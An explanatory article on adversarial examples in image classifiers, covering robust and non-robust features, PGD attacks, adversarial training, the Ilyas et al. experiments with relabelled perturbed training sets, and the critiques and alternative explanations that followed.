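# Non-robust features of image classifiers, and why Gaussian noise and pooling affect them

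## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the two kinds of feature

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of images that people have labelled. A network can label new photographs very accurately and still fail on one that someone has altered too slightly to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

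Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced such failures to patterns in the images themselves. Photographs contain many patterns that predict the label. Some, such as the outline of a truck, survive any small change to the pixels. A tiny, well-chosen change can erase or reverse others, which are called non-robust features. A network that has learned these features is accurate on ordinary photographs but easy to fool with altered ones. Two common operations in image classification affect non-robust features: adding Gaussian noise, which is random speckle, and pooling, which merges neighbouring values into one.

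### How a convolutional network labels an image

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images in ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, so experiments run quickly. ImageNet is far larger, with more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories, but researchers mostly use a reduced version with 1,000 classes. For the simplest tests, they use MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

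The classic design for this task is the convolutional neural network, which slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid of activations, which are large wherever the image matches the kernel's pattern, for instance a vertical edge. The network then typically sets negative activations to zero and applies further kernels to the new grid, repeating these steps through many layers. Finally, it computes one weighted sum of the last activations for each class and returns the class with the largest sum.

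The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall with a slight change in each weight. It then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of images many times.

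The stride is the number of positions a window moves at each step. A stride of 1 leaves the grid about as large as before, while a stride of 2 halves its width and height, leaving about a quarter of the values. AlexNet, the network that made convolutional designs famous in 2012, begins with kernels 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4. On an image 227 pixels wide, each kernel fits in (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across.

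Pooling also slides a window over a grid, but it has no weights to learn. It replaces the values in each window with a single value. If a two-by-two window holds 1, 3, 2 and 6, average pooling returns 3 and max pooling returns 6. Designers use pooling to save computation, let later layers cover a wider part of the image, and make the output less sensitive to small shifts in the object's position.

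Adding Gaussian noise to an image means adding to each pixel an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Noise can also be added to the activations inside the network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.1 changes about two thirds of the pixels by less than a tenth of the range. Unlike an adversarial change of the same size, the noise does not depend on the image or the network.

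### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label for an image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation program. Changes that the eye could hardly detect made AlexNet label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

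They also compared these changes with random noise, on handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the full range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. An image with thousands of pixels can change in thousands of independent directions. Random noise has less effect because it is spread over all of them, while an adversarial change is concentrated in the few that affect the classifier's output.

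Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the arithmetic behind this for a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose there are n values, the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative weight. Each change moves the sum in the same direction, so the sum moves by ε·m·n. This effect grows with n, even though no value changes by more than ε. Random changes of plus or minus ε mostly cancel. If all the weights have equal magnitude, the typical effect of random changes is only ε·m·√n, which is about 55 times smaller for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

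Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%. The same attack works on deep networks, which are not linear overall but use nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. On an ImageNet photograph, changing each value by 0.007 altered the label returned by the deep network GoogLeNet. That change corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

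An attack needs a limit, since an unrestricted attacker could replace the frog with a truck. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the maximum size of the change as measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.009, or roughly 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file. The attacker can instead concentrate the budget on a few pixels and change those much more.

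The standard way of searching within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the yardstick of the field. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original image x. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, leaving the weights of the network alone, and so learns for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would make the network's answer worse. Every pixel moves one small step α in the harmful direction. If the image has now left the permitted region, the attacker projects it back, which under an ℓ∞ budget means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Then the cycle starts again. In symbols, one step is

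x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ],

where y is the correct label, L the loss, ∇ its gradient with respect to the pixels and Π the projection. A single step of size ε from the original image, with no repetition, is the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor solution, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture rests on experiments, and another attack might still succeed where PGD fails.

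### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the program attacks the current version of the network at every step, puts the attacked images in place of the originals with their correct labels, and updates the weights on those. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two layers: choose the weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

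where E stands for the average over the data and the maximum runs over every change δ within the budget. The attack handles the inner maximum and the weight updates handle the outer minimum.

The adversarial examples used for training have to come from a strong attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on their own one-step examples and cut its error on such examples, for handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead trained the same kind of network on images with random noise within the same limit, as a control, the error stayed at 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another. They argue that zero-mean noise has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum, so most noisy images are no harder than clean ones. The improvement to 17.9% looks less impressive in light of later work by Mądry and colleagues, who found that networks trained against the one-step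 attack with a large budget learned to handle its narrow range of examples but had no resistance to PGD.

Training against PGD gave partial protection from it. On CIFAR-10, the large network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. An adversarially trained network reached 87.3% on clean images, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. These early results are not a current record, but the pattern of a large gain under attack and a loss on clean images needs explaining, and more computation does not simply remove it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, varied the number of training images and found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when images were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, and hurt it when they were plentiful. If adversarial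 training merely supplied extra training examples, it should not hurt a network that already has plenty, so the network must be losing something useful on clean images.

### What makes a feature useful, robust or non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues defined what was lost, using the simplest case of two classes, with the correct label y written as +1 or −1. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into one number. It might measure how furry the object looks, or it might be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. They shifted and scaled every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look stronger.

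A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature's sign matches the label and negative when it doesn't, so its average measures how well the feature predicts the label. The feature's usefulness is the largest ρ for which the inequality holds. When the two classes are equally common, this is the ordinary correlation between feature and label, which is at most 1. Flipping the sign of a negatively correlated feature makes it useful.

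To define robustness, Ilyas and colleagues let an adversary alter each image first. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where the minimum runs over all the changes δ that the adversary may make to x. The minimum stands inside the average, so the adversary may pick a different change for every image. The value on the left is the robust usefulness of the feature.

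A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero and a robust usefulness below zero. On clean images, it points to the correct label more often or more strongly than to the wrong one. Under attack, it points to the wrong label on average, so it misleads a classifier that gives it weight and does more harm than a feature that carries no information.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the set of permitted changes to the image, which people choose to match what they themselves fail to notice. A feature that is robust to small changes can become non-robust when larger changes are permitted. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is a human-centred notion, because a faint texture that predicts "frog" is as valid a feature for a learning algorithm to use as a pair of bulging eyes. They also conceded that their definitions are looser than the idea behind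 them, since a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can qualify as useful and non-robust.

### Why ordinary training uses both kinds

In this framework a classifier is a set of features with a weight for each. It adds up the weighted features, plus a constant b, and returns the sign of the total. A deep network has the same form if one takes the activations just before its final layer as the features. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues considered is the negative of the average product of label and total,

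− E[ y · ( b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … ) ].

When the classes are equally common, the constant drops out and the loss is −(w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + …). Each feature affects this loss only through its usefulness ρ, not its robust usefulness. Ordinary training therefore does not favor a robust feature over a non-robust one with the same ρ, and any feature with ρ above zero can lower the loss. The adversarial loss includes the minimum over δ, so a feature that an attacker can reverse raises the loss.

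Tsipras and colleagues built a small artificial dataset in which ordinary training favours the non-robust features. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the correct label y (+1 or −1) with probability p, say 95%, and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η·y, where η is small. Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03·y but reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the average of the weak coordinates and give little weight to the strong one.

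An adversary who can move every coordinate by at most 2η = 0.06 cannot change the sign of the strong coordinate, which is either +1 or −1. But the adversary can shift the mean of each weak coordinate from +0.03·y to −0.03·y, so that their average points to the wrong label about 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on this dataset, any classifier with a clean error of at most e has an accuracy under attack of at most e·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

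The theorem concerns a dataset constructed for the purpose, so natural images may not force the same choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues described another artificial dataset on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training still produces an accurate but non-robust one. The tendency of ordinary training to use non-robust features is thus more general than the unavoidable loss of accuracy. There is some sign of this tendency in real data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a matching theoretical result. In the models it examines, the trade-off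 between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust features. The ones that cause trouble are also useful, so discarding them lowers accuracy unless robust features can replace them.

### A formula for linear features

How far an attack can shift a feature is hard to compute for a deep network. For a linear feature it takes a few lines, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out. Let a be a list of weights, one for each pixel value, and let a·x be the weighted sum of the pixels. Assume that the data have mean zero, and let s be the standard deviation of a·x over the data. Dividing by s gives the variance of one that the definition demands:

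f(x) = a·x / s.

Suppose an adversary adds a change δ to the image. Because the feature is linear, the change simply adds a term:

y · f(x + δ) = y · f(x) + y · (a·δ) / s.

The adversary wants the last term as low as possible, with the ℓ2 norm of δ no greater than ε. The weighted sum a·δ is most negative when δ points exactly opposite to a, and its value is then −ε‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. If y is −1 the adversary reverses the direction of δ and does the same damage. Every image therefore loses the same amount, ε‖a‖/s. Taking the average over the data gives

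robust usefulness = ρ − εr, with r = ‖a‖ / s.

The feature's fragility, r, is how far its value moves per unit of change in the image. The feature stays robust as long as ε is smaller than ρ/r. For an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget, the derivation is the same except that the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖a‖. That sum is m·n in the earlier notation for linear classifiers, so the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues is a special case of the formula.

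Multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies s by ten and leaves r unchanged, so ‖a‖ can be set to 1 without loss of generality. Then r = 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the data along the direction a. Directions in which the data vary little are therefore fragile. If images have a standard deviation of 0.25 along some direction, scaling it to one multiplies both the data and the adversary's change by 4. If the standard deviation is 5, the scaling divides both by 5, so a change of the same size has little effect.

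Goh plotted both quantities for the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the principal directions of the data as features. The first is the direction in which the images vary most, the second is the one in which they vary most among the rest, and so on. The directions with little variation, which correspond to fine detail, were less robust, as the formula requires. They were also less useful individually, and no single direction stood out as both useful and fragile. Goh obtained such a feature by adding up all the directions below a certain level of robustness, each with the sign that agreed with the label. This shows in photographs the mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues described, in which many faint signals, each nearly useless alone, add up to a strong one that a small change can reverse. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses a synthetic dataset with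 a similar structure, in which the robust features have high amplitude and the non-robust ones have low amplitude and are more numerous.

Ilyas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way, by studying two classes whose images follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread. The best classifier for such data measures distance in standard deviations, so a short step along a low-variance direction counts as a large distance. The limit on the adversary's changes uses the ℓ2 norm, which measures length the same way in every direction. In their model, vulnerability is exactly the mismatch between these two measures of distance, and for a given total variance it is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. With adversarial training, the classifier learns a wider spread than the true one, in effect treating the low-variance directions as more variable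 than they are, which reduces the mismatch.

### A worked example with two features

This example uses made-up numbers for two uncorrelated linear features with perpendicular weights. The robust feature, f₁, has usefulness ρ₁ = 0.8 and fragility r₁ = 0.2. The fragile feature, f₂, has ρ₂ = 0.5 and r₂ = 4. For an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.5, Goh's formula gives a robust usefulness of 0.8 − 0.5·0.2 = 0.7 for f₁ and 0.5 − 0.5·4 = −1.5 for f₂, so f₂ is useful but non-robust under this budget.

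Ordinary training, here by least squares, looks for the weights w₁ and w₂ that bring the total w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ as close as possible to the label. It minimises

E[ (y − w₁f₁ − w₂f₂)² ] = 1 − 2(0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂) + w₁² + w₂².

The right-hand side follows because y² is always 1, each feature has variance one, and the product of the two features averages zero. Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives −1.6 + 2w₁ = 0, so w₁ = 0.8. Doing the same for w₂ gives −1 + 2w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 0.5. Each feature's weight equals its usefulness, and the fragilities 0.2 and 4 do not appear in the calculation.

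The margin of an image is y times the total. It is positive when the classifier is right. On clean images the mean margin is

0.8·0.8 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89.

For the attack one needs the fragility of the total. Per unit of change in the image, f₁ can move the total by 0.8·0.2 = 0.16 and f₂ can move it by 0.5·4 = 2. The two effects lie in perpendicular directions, so they combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

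√(0.16² + 2²) = √4.0256 ≈ 2.006.

With a budget of 0.5, the adversary lowers every margin by 0.5·2.006 ≈ 1.003. The mean margin falls to 0.89 − 1.003 ≈ −0.11, which puts the average image on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

The attack lowers the average of y·f₁ only from 0.8 to about 0.79, but it lowers the average of y·f₂ from 0.5 to about −1.49. The fragile feature, f₂, accounts for more than 99% of the drop in margin, although it supplied 28% of the clean margin.

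Some images can still be classified correctly when the mean margin is negative. If we also assume that the margins are normally distributed, we can convert them into accuracies. Their standard deviation is √(0.89 − 0.89²) ≈ 0.31, which gives an accuracy of 99.8% on clean images and about 36% under attack. A classifier that used only f₁, with the same weight of 0.8, would have a mean margin of 0.64, which the attack would reduce by only 0.08. Its accuracy would be about 91% on clean images and 88% under attack. Least squares on clean images never produces that classifier, because dropping f₂ raises the mean squared error from 0.11 to 0.36. The weight of f₂ falls only if something in the training, such as added noise, penalizes its fragility.

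## The experiments that tie adversarial examples to non-robust features

A network gives less weight to non-robust features when its training penalizes them. Ordinary training should have the same effect if the images are changed so that those features no longer predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on deep networks. They altered the training images so that, as far as possible, only robust features predicted the label, and checked whether ordinary training then produced a robust network. They also built training sets from which a network could learn the correct classes only through non-robust features.

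Both experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs that merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. The standard network was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual attack had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, whose images have many more pixels.

### A training set filtered through a robust network

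Because nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to determine which features to keep. The features that such a network uses, meaning the activations just before its final layer, should be mostly robust. The researchers aimed to build a training set in which these features predict the label as well as before and all other features are uncorrelated with it.

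Let g(x) be the list of activations that the robust network computes for an image x. The construction works as follows for a training image x of a truck.

1. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class. Suppose it shows a frog.
2. Compute the distance between the activations for the frog and those for the truck, ‖g(frog) − g(truck)‖.
3. Change the frog's pixels slightly in the direction that shrinks this distance, keeping every value between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, repeat this 1,000 times.
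4. Store the final image with the label "truck".

The search resembles a PGD attack, but without a perturbation budget. Each step has length 0.1, so 1,000 steps could cover a distance of 100, which is more than the maximum distance between two CIFAR-10 images (√3072 ≈ 55). The search can therefore turn the frog into something completely different.

Features of the random starting image that the robust network ignores, such as a faint texture in the frog photograph, may survive all 1,000 steps. But the starting images are unrelated to the labels, so these leftover features do not predict the label over the whole training set. This reasoning assumes that the search does not change the ignored features. Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee that, because they had no access to features outside the network.

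The search might also simplify images in a way that makes any network trained on them more robust, whichever network serves as the filter. To control for this, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one. The resulting images mostly still looked like their starting points, so a person might see a frog labeled "truck". This is expected if an ordinary network relies on fragile features, because small changes to an image are then enough to match the network's activations.

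They trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Clean images | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust training set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

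At ε = 0.25, changing only the images raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control network did slightly better on clean images but had almost no resistance to attack. The gain therefore depends on using a robust network as the filter, and the search alone does not produce it.

Because a weak attack can make a network look robust when it isn't, Ilyas and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps to as many as 2,500 and also tried an attack with a different loss function. Accuracy at ε = 0.25 levelled off at about 48% in both cases. Starting the search from random noise instead of a photograph gave almost the same result for the robust set, with 84.1% accuracy on clean images and 48.3% under attack. The control set made from noise gave 45.6% on clean images, much lower than the one made from photographs, perhaps because its images differed too much from real ones.

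Training on the robust dataset gave only part of the robustness that adversarial training gives. Under attack at ε = 0.25, the new network correctly classified 77% of its own training images, 62% of unseen images made by the same procedure, and 48% of ordinary test images. So about half of the 29-point drop comes from imperfect generalization to new images, and the other half from the difference between altered and real photographs.

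*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, argues that neither the architecture nor the training program can be the whole explanation for fragility. The same kind of network, trained with the same program, was fragile when trained on the original images and partly robust when trained on the altered ones. The reply adds that the data may not be the whole explanation either, since some architectures might be unable to learn the fragile features in a dataset. Others have since retested the robust training set, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes the wider account.

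### Slightly perturbed images with new labels

The robust training set shows that removing some features makes a network less vulnerable, but not that those features were useful. They might have been patterns specific to the training images, which a network learns by overfitting and which don't help it classify new photographs. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which each image's label matches its non-robust features but nothing that a person can see.

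They started with an ordinarily trained network and an image, for example of a dog. They chose a target class, such as "cat", and ran a 100-step PGD attack within the usual budget to make the network classify the image as "cat". They then stored the perturbed image with the label "cat". A person would still see a dog and think the label was a mistake. The change is small, so the robust features still indicate a dog. But the network now classifies the image as "cat", so some non-robust features must indicate a cat.

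Ilyas and colleagues made two such sets, which differ only in the choice of target:

- In D_rand, the target is random, with every class equally likely. The original class of an image therefore gives no information about its new label.
- In D_det, the true class determines the target, which is always the next class on the list. In CIFAR-10, every airplane becomes a "car", every car a "bird", every bird a "cat", and so on until every truck becomes an "airplane".

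They trained a new network from scratch on each set and tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The networks did far better, although almost every label in D_rand and every label in D_det looks wrong to a person. Results on Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because its classes differ so much in size. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes, so unless the test images are balanced, a network that recognizes little besides dogs can score well.

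Engstrom and colleagues explain why overfitting cannot produce this result. Suppose the original network had accidentally associated a meaningless pattern with the class "cat". The attack would then add this pattern to images to make the original network classify them as cats, and the new network would learn the same association. But the pattern has no connection with cats in ordinary photographs, so the new network would do no better than guessing on them. An accuracy of 43.7% or 63.3% means that the perturbations contain something that also helps to classify unmodified photographs.

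Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images that other researchers collected. The network trained on D_rand scored 55% and the one trained on D_det 44%, so the results do not depend on peculiarities of the usual test set.

### Why D_det is the harder test

A small change to an image does not easily reverse a robust feature, but it can still shift the feature slightly. In D_rand, the labels are random, so robust features start out uncorrelated with them. The attack then pushes each image slightly towards its new label in every feature the attacked network uses, including the robust ones. This can create a faint correlation between robust features and the new labels, which a network can learn from.

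The two made-up features from the earlier worked example show the size of the effect. With the same classifier and budget, the attack shifts the robust feature f₁ (usefulness 0.8) by about 0.008 towards the new label t, and the fragile feature f₂ (usefulness 0.5) by about 1.99. In D_rand, where both features start at zero correlation with t, the averages become

E[t·f₁] ≈ 0.008 and E[t·f₂] ≈ 1.99.

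In D_det every image receives the opposite label, so the features start at −0.8 and −0.5. The same shifts give

E[t·f₁] ≈ −0.79 and E[t·f₂] ≈ 1.49.

The robust feature helps a little in D_rand, but in D_det it strongly predicts the new label with the wrong sign. A network that uses it this way fits the training set well and then makes mistakes on ordinary photographs. If a network trained on D_det still classifies ordinary photographs accurately, it must be using features that the attack reversed, and their benefit must outweigh the harm done by the robust ones.

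Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the accuracy the robust features could explain. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took the ten weighted sums of pixels it computes, one for each class. One can calculate the worst possible attack on a linear feature exactly, so Goh could prove that each feature stayed useful for at least one class under any ℓ2 change of up to 0.25. He then trained one linear classifier on D_rand and another on D_det, using only these ten features, and tested both on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

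The classifier trained on D_rand scored 23.5%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that total matches the result of Ilyas and colleagues for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so robust features appear to contribute a larger share, more than a third of the total, or about a quarter after subtracting 10% from both scores. Goh also called 23.5% a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might leak more. The classifier trained on D_det scored only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that the D_rand result needs caution but that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on D_det.

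Engstrom and colleagues accepted the criticism of D_rand and replied that leakage was one reason they built D_det. In their view, D_rand still shows that a network can learn from images whose labels make no sense to people. The evidence that non-robust features are enough by themselves comes from D_det.

D_det also resolves a problem that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in their definition of non-robust features, which includes mixtures of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. An attack on such a mixture reverses only the useless part, so a network trained on the resulting images would associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs. The networks trained on D_det did not fail, so at least some of the features they learned must be both fragile and useful.

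### Checking which features the networks learned

If the explanation is right, the result should disappear when the perturbations lack non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt D_rand and D_det by attacking an adversarially trained network. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answer, so the attack cannot add strong non-robust features that indicate the new label. Training on the new versions reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 63.3% to 25.2% for D_rand and from 43.7% to 5.8% for D_det. The 25.2% is close to Goh's 23.5% and may come from the same leakage.

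They then tested the D_det networks on ordinary photographs with shifted labels, counting "car" as the correct answer for an airplane. This measures how far a network has learned the visible shapes together with their wrong labels:

| Network attacked to build D_det | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |

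The new network relied mostly on the non-robust features when the perturbations were made against the ordinary network, even though the visible shapes also predicted the training labels. Perturbations made against the robust network led it to learn the shapes instead and classify airplanes as cars.

Other researchers obtained the same effect. The journal *Distill* invited comments on the paper, and in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reported no failed replications. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were both skeptical at first, each wrote their own code for the D_det experiment.

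The strength of the effect varied, however. In Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, the network trained on D_det with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 scored 33.2% with the true labels and 27.3% with the shifted ones. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the scores were 23.7% and 40.4%. The visible shapes therefore had more influence than the perturbations in the ℓ∞ case, although the true-label score was still more than twice the rate of guessing. Networks can thus learn non-robust features when robust ones are available, but they do not always rely on them more. A reviewer of Ilyas and colleagues had asked how much the result depends on the size of the budget. Nakkiran's figures do not answer this, because he also used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and only 10 attack steps.

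A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), perturbed CIFAR-10 images towards other classes, gave them the labels of those classes, and removed every image that originally showed a cat. A network trained on the remaining images could still classify unmodified photographs of cats, so it must have learned the class from perturbations added to images of other things.

The same network failed on frogs. The attack had pushed the cat images towards "frog", so removing them left nothing in the training set to teach the network that class. The network tended to call frogs "trucks", the label given to the perturbed frog images. It had learned to recognize cats from perturbations alone, but had also learned to connect the visible features of frogs with the wrong class.

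### Why attacks transfer between networks

An adversarial example computed for one network often transfers, meaning that it also fools another network with different initial weights, a different architecture or different training images. In Nakkiran's tests, ordinary ℓ2 attacks on one ResNet-18 also made a second, separately trained ResNet-18 return the attacker's chosen class 82.5% of the time. Fragile features in the data would explain transfer, because separate networks can learn the same features, and an attack that reverses them will work on every network that learned them. Transfer would be surprising if each network had its own accidental weaknesses.

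Ilyas and colleagues derived a prediction from this and tested it on five architectures. They trained each one on the D_det set made with ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. High accuracy means the architecture is good at learning the non-robust features that ResNet-50 uses. They also trained each architecture on the original images and counted how often adversarial examples computed for ResNet-50 fooled it.

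Architectures that learned more from D_det were also easier to fool with transferred attacks. VGG learned much less from D_det than the others. The pattern held when Ilyas and colleagues counted a transferred attack as successful only if the second network returned the exact class the attacker chose.

The correlation comes from only five architectures, and it has another possible explanation. Both measurements depend on how closely a network resembles ResNet-50, so networks that resemble it in other ways might also score high on both. Some further support comes from Nakkiran, who built perturbations that do not transfer and found that networks could not learn the true classes from them. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this case fits the same trend line. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) extends the account and treats a network's robust and non-robust features as entangled.

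### Learning from other kinds of wrong labels

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that something other than the perturbations might explain these results. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the images, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, unperturbed and with their wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set, compared with 43.7% for training on D_det.

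In another version, Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits and then had it label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels correctly classified 91% of handwritten digits. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures beforehand to match those of the digits.

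Wallace attributes the results to distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one from its outputs. Every label in these experiments comes from a trained network, so even a wrong label carries information about how that network works. D_det and D_rand would then be special cases of learning from a network's errors, where the errors come from attacks.

Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed with the description but not with the objection. Their experiments also worked when the new network had a different architecture, so it could not have copied the old network's weights. It could copy the old network's features, but these help on real photographs only if they correlate with the correct labels there. In their example, a mediocre network has learned that green backgrounds indicate frogs, so it labels a horse on grass as a "frog". A new network trained on this mistake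 learns the same connection, which often gives the right answer on real frogs.

They also denied that training on enough of a network's outputs necessarily makes a second network imitate it. A linear classifier with d inputs can be determined by d + 1 suitably labelled points, but a deep network can fit its whole training set in many different ways, so two networks that agree on those images may still disagree elsewhere. For example, the original network gave almost all of Nakkiran's perturbed images their new labels, yet a network trained on them did not learn the true classes.

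Wallace's results show that training on wrong labels can work without any perturbation, so surprising accuracy alone is not evidence for non-robust features. His experiments also leave open which features the new network learned. It could have learned robust features, such as a green background, because nothing in his training sets works against them. In D_det, however, the visible shapes work against the correct answer, and the effect disappears when the perturbations come from an attack on a robust network. Distillation alone does not explain either finding without some account of which features the old network passes on.

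*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) challenges the argument more directly with a geometric explanation. It proposes that natural images lie on a surface within the space of all possible images, and that a network's decision boundary runs close to this surface. In its illustration, the boundary dips a distance ε below photographs of cats and rises a distance ε above photographs of guacamole. An attack moves each cat image down by 2ε and each guacamole image up by 2ε, so that both cross the boundary.

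A second network now trains on the moved images with their new labels. An image labelled "guacamole" lies below the position of each original cat. The second network can fit the labels by placing its boundary between the two positions, roughly where the first network had it. The original cats are then back on the "cat" side, so the second network classifies them correctly.

In this picture, all natural images have a height of zero, so height does not distinguish their classes. Yet the second network learns to classify these images by training on changes in height. If deep networks behave this way, good accuracy after training on D_det does not prove that the perturbations reversed features that are useful in natural images.

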